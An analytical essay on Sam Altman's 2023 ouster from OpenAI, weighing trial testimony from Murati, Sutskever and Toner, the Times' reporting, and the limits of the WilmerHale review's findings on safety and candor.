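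A trial exhibit appears to be the private memo. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes it as a list of complaints, dated 30 September 2022, that Murati had apparently given to Altman. Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing chaos, that priorities kept changing, and that she was hearing Altman's criticisms of her from others instead of from him. If this is the document the Times meant, Murati wrote the memo more than a year before the firing, and it is milder than the "playbook". It reads like an executive asking her boss to manage better. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive.

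Altman answered these accusations in court the following week. According to Wang's live updates, he called his removal an "incredible betrayal", said there were "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board.

### Why they backed his return

The directors expected Murati, as interim chief executive, to reassure the staff, but she did not. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

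Murati explained herself differently, saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her messages from that weekend show that she had sided with Altman by then. The two exchanged 78 texts between the evening of 19 November and the next morning. She told him that things were "directionally very bad" and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the board's decision. She would not sign the board's statement defending the firing. In the same texts, however, she said that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why Altman could not be chief executive. She had therefore heard the board's reasons, though they may not have persuaded her, when she told staff in March 2024 that she still found its actions "perplexing".

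Murati's conduct is less contradictory than it looks, since an executive can tell directors that her boss is manipulative and still think that firing him without warning will wreck the company. Toner's complaint is harder to answer, because Murati let employees believe that the directors had no basis for firing Altman when she knew that some of their material had come from her.

Sutskever changed sides more abruptly. On the night of 19 November, Brockman's wife, Anna, tearfully asked him in OpenAI's lobby to reconsider, and the Times reported that he stood "stone-faced". By morning he had signed the employee letter. The Times reported that he publicly expressed regret, but not why he changed his mind. The Observer quoted the reason he gave at the trial: "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." It also reported that he called the reversal a "Hail Mary", a last desperate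 attempt, although Wang applied the phrase to the firing.

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. Reuters reported that he also stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft was offering to hire all of them. He did not withdraw his criticism of Altman when he changed sides. In WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he still defends the decision to fire Altman, arguing that executives without correct information cannot reach any grand goal, and blames his fellow directors for haste, inexperience and poor legal advice.

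Money is another possible motive, since Sutskever held a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He said in his deposition that, on the day after the firing, he had not worried about losing it, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what he had thought it was worth. The stake makes his criticism of Altman more credible, because his evidence could have hurt a company he partly owned.

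| What the Times reported | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever led the directors (18 November) | Partly confirmed | He began the talks and wanted Altman fired, but the directors commissioned the memo |
| He resented his diminished role and Pachocki's promotion (18 November, 9 December) | Unresolved | The dispute is in his memo, but as an example of Altman's lying |
| His vote was unexpected (21 November) | Contradicted, except as Altman's side saw it | He had considered removal for at least a year |
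| He told directors he might quit (9 December) | Unresolved | Unnamed sources against his lawyer's denial |
| He approached directors (7 March) | Confirmed, though probably in September | Toner's testimony and Hagey's account of the email |
| Murati approached directors (7 March) | Unresolved, and doubtful | She said they came to her, and Sutskever's hint to Toner fits that |
| Murati complained of manipulation and had written to Altman about his behaviour (7 March) | Confirmed in substance | Her testimony and the 2022 document |
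| Directors feared losing both executives (7 March) | Unresolved | Only unnamed sources support it |

### What the Times missed in 2023

The December reconstruction missed the memo and Murati's part in it. It has one sentence saying that other employees had complained to the board. Murati appears as a bystander who could not tell Nadella why the directors had acted and then joined Altman's supporters at his house. The Times corrected that account in March 2024, before the trial and despite her public objection. This was the best original reporting in its coverage of the two executives.

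Hagey appears to have been the first to describe Sutskever's documents in detail, in the Journal on 28 March 2025. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarised her account of self-destructing PDFs that Sutskever sent to Toner through Gmail. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, called her article by far the most complete and best researched. But Sutskever denied under oath her claim that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, and he said he had not spoken to her for the article. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the New Yorker writers Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described more of the material in April 2026.

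Sutskever's precautions against leaks and the directors' refusal to give examples in public help explain the delay. The directors' silence also protected Murati. Her name was first on the employee letter, and the hundreds of colleagues who signed after her could not have known that the directors had relied partly on her complaints.

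## The WilmerHale review and whether safety was the reason

The deal that brought Altman back called for a law firm to establish why the board had fired him. Taylor and Summers led the new board's Special Committee, which hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the prior board's advisers and other witnesses. They examined the complaints about management and governance made to the prior board, and other issues they identified themselves.

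OpenAI released about 400 words on the review and its findings. Taylor explained them on a call with reporters while Altman sat next to him, according to a Washington Post report that Mowshowitz quoted on thezvi. The Times, like other outlets, therefore had to rely largely on the company's account of its own lawyers' work to report the outcome. Its readers had learned more the day before from the article about Murati, which described her complaints and the directors' worries about the OpenAI Startup Fund, neither of which OpenAI's summary mentions.

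### What the lawyers found

WilmerHale's main finding was that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing. It also concluded that the board's public claim that Altman was "not consistently candid" had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This helps the directors, because Altman's allies suspected a coup, but it means only that the directors had given their real reasons. The summary includes no finding on whether Altman had in fact misled them. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, noted that it also did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

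WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. This finding, too, concerns the directors' motives. It does not establish that the products were safe or that OpenAI had told investors the truth, although the Washington Post reported that the firm "did not find any problems" in these areas. The difference mattered because the US Securities and Exchange Commission was then investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

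The summary is more critical of the directors' procedure. According to the summary, they acted on an "abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. They expected his removal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Most of this is hard to dispute. Much of the directors' written evidence came from one executive, and questioning Altman would have tested it, though it would also have given him time to rally his supporters.

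Lastly, the lawyers found that the prior board had acted "within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

### Why this is weaker than "cleared"

A board can be allowed to dismiss a chief executive without being required to. WilmerHale's description would fit an executive who had done nothing wrong, since a board with broad discretion does not need to prove misconduct. It would also fit one who had misled his directors about something they could have chosen to forgive. The summary does not indicate which of these applied to Altman, or what standard the lawyers used to decide when a board must remove an executive.

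Some readers interpret the finding by their own standard. Mowshowitz, for example, holds that a chief executive who lies to the board to subvert it must go, "full stop". By that rule, the finding would mean WilmerHale had not established that Altman lied in this way. But nothing in the summary suggests that the lawyers applied so strict a rule, and many boards would respond to such lies with only a warning or closer supervision.

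Several outlets nevertheless reported something close to an acquittal. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the investigation "found no wrongdoing". Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors*, wrote that according to the board it had "exonerated" him. Neither term appears in OpenAI's summary. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) also overstates the finding, but the article's first sentence clears him only of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Gerut wrote that the review found the board should not have fired Altman, which also goes further than the lawyers did. The Associated Press report published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation, reinstates him* avoided the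 problem by quoting the company. "Full confidence" was the new board's opinion after the review, not a WilmerHale finding.

### How much the review is worth

Toner and McCauley said in a short joint statement that day that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". WilmerHale had therefore heard the accusation in its strongest form, but the public summary describes it only as a loss of trust.

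A person WilmerHale had interviewed told the Washington Post that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the committee wanted the affair to go away quietly. The concern about confidentiality is serious because Altman was running the company again while employees were deciding what to tell the lawyers. In an interview quoted in Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*, Toner said that during the five days of the crisis, people who had had terrible experiences with Altman found it very hard to speak up because they feared he would stay in power and make their lives miserable. OpenAI created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but announced it only on the day the review ended.

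Still, the review was not simply a whitewash. A committee that only wanted to vindicate Altman would have had little reason to announce that the candor statement gave the board's real reasons, or that the board had been entitled to fire him. Taylor went further on the press call, saying that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). That conclusion is not in the written summary, and it contradicts the talk of a coup.

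In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had told them of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman, and that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify WilmerHale's conclusion. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* summarised their reply, which relied heavily on the review and stressed its finding that safety concerns had not driven the decision to fire Altman. They added that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

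Their own experience of Altman is evidence, but it covers a period in which he had strong reasons to behave well. Their argument from the review is weaker, because Toner and McCauley were complaining about what Altman had done, and a finding about why the directors fired him cannot show that he did not do it.

In March 2024, most people assumed that WilmerHale had written a full report, which would have helped outsiders judge all this. The Associated Press wrote that OpenAI had not released the report, and OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted it that day. But in April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. Altman recalled that the new board members had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed that. OpenAI's summary is consistent with the New Yorker's account. It states that WilmerHale "briefed the Special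 Committee several times" and does not mention a written report.

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for receiving the findings orally. Companies that expect lawsuits often ask their lawyers to report this way, because an opponent can try to obtain a document in court, and Musk had sued OpenAI a week before the review ended. But only a small group can check the summary against the findings, and most of that group had already decided to keep Altman.

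### The evidence against a quarrel over safety

The review is also evidence against the first explanation the Times gave, a conflict over AI safety. Earlier evidence against it came from the message that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to employees on 18 November, the day after the firing. Lightcap, who had spoken to the directors several times with his colleagues, ruled out both malfeasance and safety practices and attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". He was not a director and could only pass on what he had heard. But Shear, whom the directors had chosen, also denied that they had acted over any particular disagreement on safety. At the end of November, Toner wrote on X that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

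Toner's denial is especially credible because citing a safety emergency would have made the firing easier to defend. Many people who worried about AI would have applauded a board that fired its chief executive to prevent a disaster. She said instead that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Murati later testified that her concerns were about management.

In a 2025 post, Mowshowitz called the safety explanation "a false narrative" spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone who fears AI. He may be right about much of the commentary, but the Times attributed its version to people familiar with Sutskever's thinking, and nothing public shows that they were on Altman's side. Sutskever may well have worried about safety but fired Altman for another reason.

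### The complaints about safety oversight

Several of the directors' complaints concerned safety, though in a narrower sense than the Times first reported. Keach Hagey described two of them in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. In the winter of 2022, the board was considering three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Altman told the directors that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board, which reviewed new releases, had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

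Around the same time, Microsoft began testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. The independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

The first incident is more damaging to Altman because he made a definite statement that Toner could check against the records. He could have been misinformed, or have confused a planned approval with a completed one. In the second incident, Microsoft ran the test, and the complaint is that Altman did not mention it. Neither account includes evidence that the features or the test harmed anyone. But the directors could not judge whether OpenAI was being careful if its chief executive gave them wrong information about which products had passed review. The Sutskever memo, almost a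 year later, contains a similar complaint about GPT-4 Turbo.

The launch of ChatGPT is a weaker example. Fortune reported that Toner said in her May 2024 podcast interview that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". It is odd that the directors of a nonprofit learned of its most important product this way, but ChatGPT did not look so important in November 2022. Taylor and Summers pointed out that OpenAI had released it as a research project, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. A chief executive could reasonably have thought that a new interface for an existing model did not need the board's attention. The episode is poor evidence of deceit, though it does show how little the directors knew about the company's plans.

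The complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies and said publicly that OpenAI would manage it. According to Hagey, a director overheard someone at a dinner party in the summer of 2023 complaining that the fund's profits were not going to OpenAI's investors. The directors then spent months establishing that Altman legally owned the fund. Executives first said the arrangement was for tax reasons, then said it had been quicker to set up and was temporary. OpenAI said Altman earned no fees or profits from the fund, and transferred control of it to someone else in the weeks after the review.

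If OpenAI is right about the money, Altman gained little or nothing. Toner objected that he had not told the directors about his ownership while presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company. WilmerHale's finding that "OpenAI's finances" did not prompt the firing does not address her objection, which concerned Altman's disclosures, not the company's accounts. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy on the day it announced the review's outcome.

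### Safety or honesty

The testimony in *Musk v. Altman* makes it harder to separate concerns about safety from concerns about honesty and oversight. Most of the six factors McCauley accepted in her deposition concerned safety, but a lawyer worded them, so the list may reflect Musk's case as much as her priorities. When the jury heard her testimony, reporters mostly noted complaints about honesty and oversight.

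McCauley, Toner and Altman all testified about the firing, and none of them described a dispute over whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. They disagreed about whether Altman had told the directors the truth, and some of the disputed statements were about safety procedures. WilmerHale's finding on product safety can therefore be literally correct and still mislead. The directors could have been alarmed that Altman might have misrepresented whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, even if they didn't think the model was dangerous.

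OpenAI's purpose also made honesty matter more to the directors. In their March 2024 statement, Toner and McCauley wrote that accountability is important in any company but "paramount" when a company is building such a powerful technology. According to Semafor's summary of the New Yorker investigation, some directors took a similar view of the memos on Altman's conduct, and people close to him doubted whether he could be trusted to lead the development of transformative AI. Directors of an ordinary software company might have tolerated a chief executive who was careless about which features had passed review.

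The evidence favours the explanation that the board fired Altman over honesty rather than the pace of development. Toner denied wanting to slow the company down, and no public document or testimony shows the directors asking Altman to delay or withdraw a product before they fired him. If honesty was the reason, he could have kept his job by giving the directors accurate information, even while releasing the same products on the same dates, whereas a dispute over pace would have required him to slow down.
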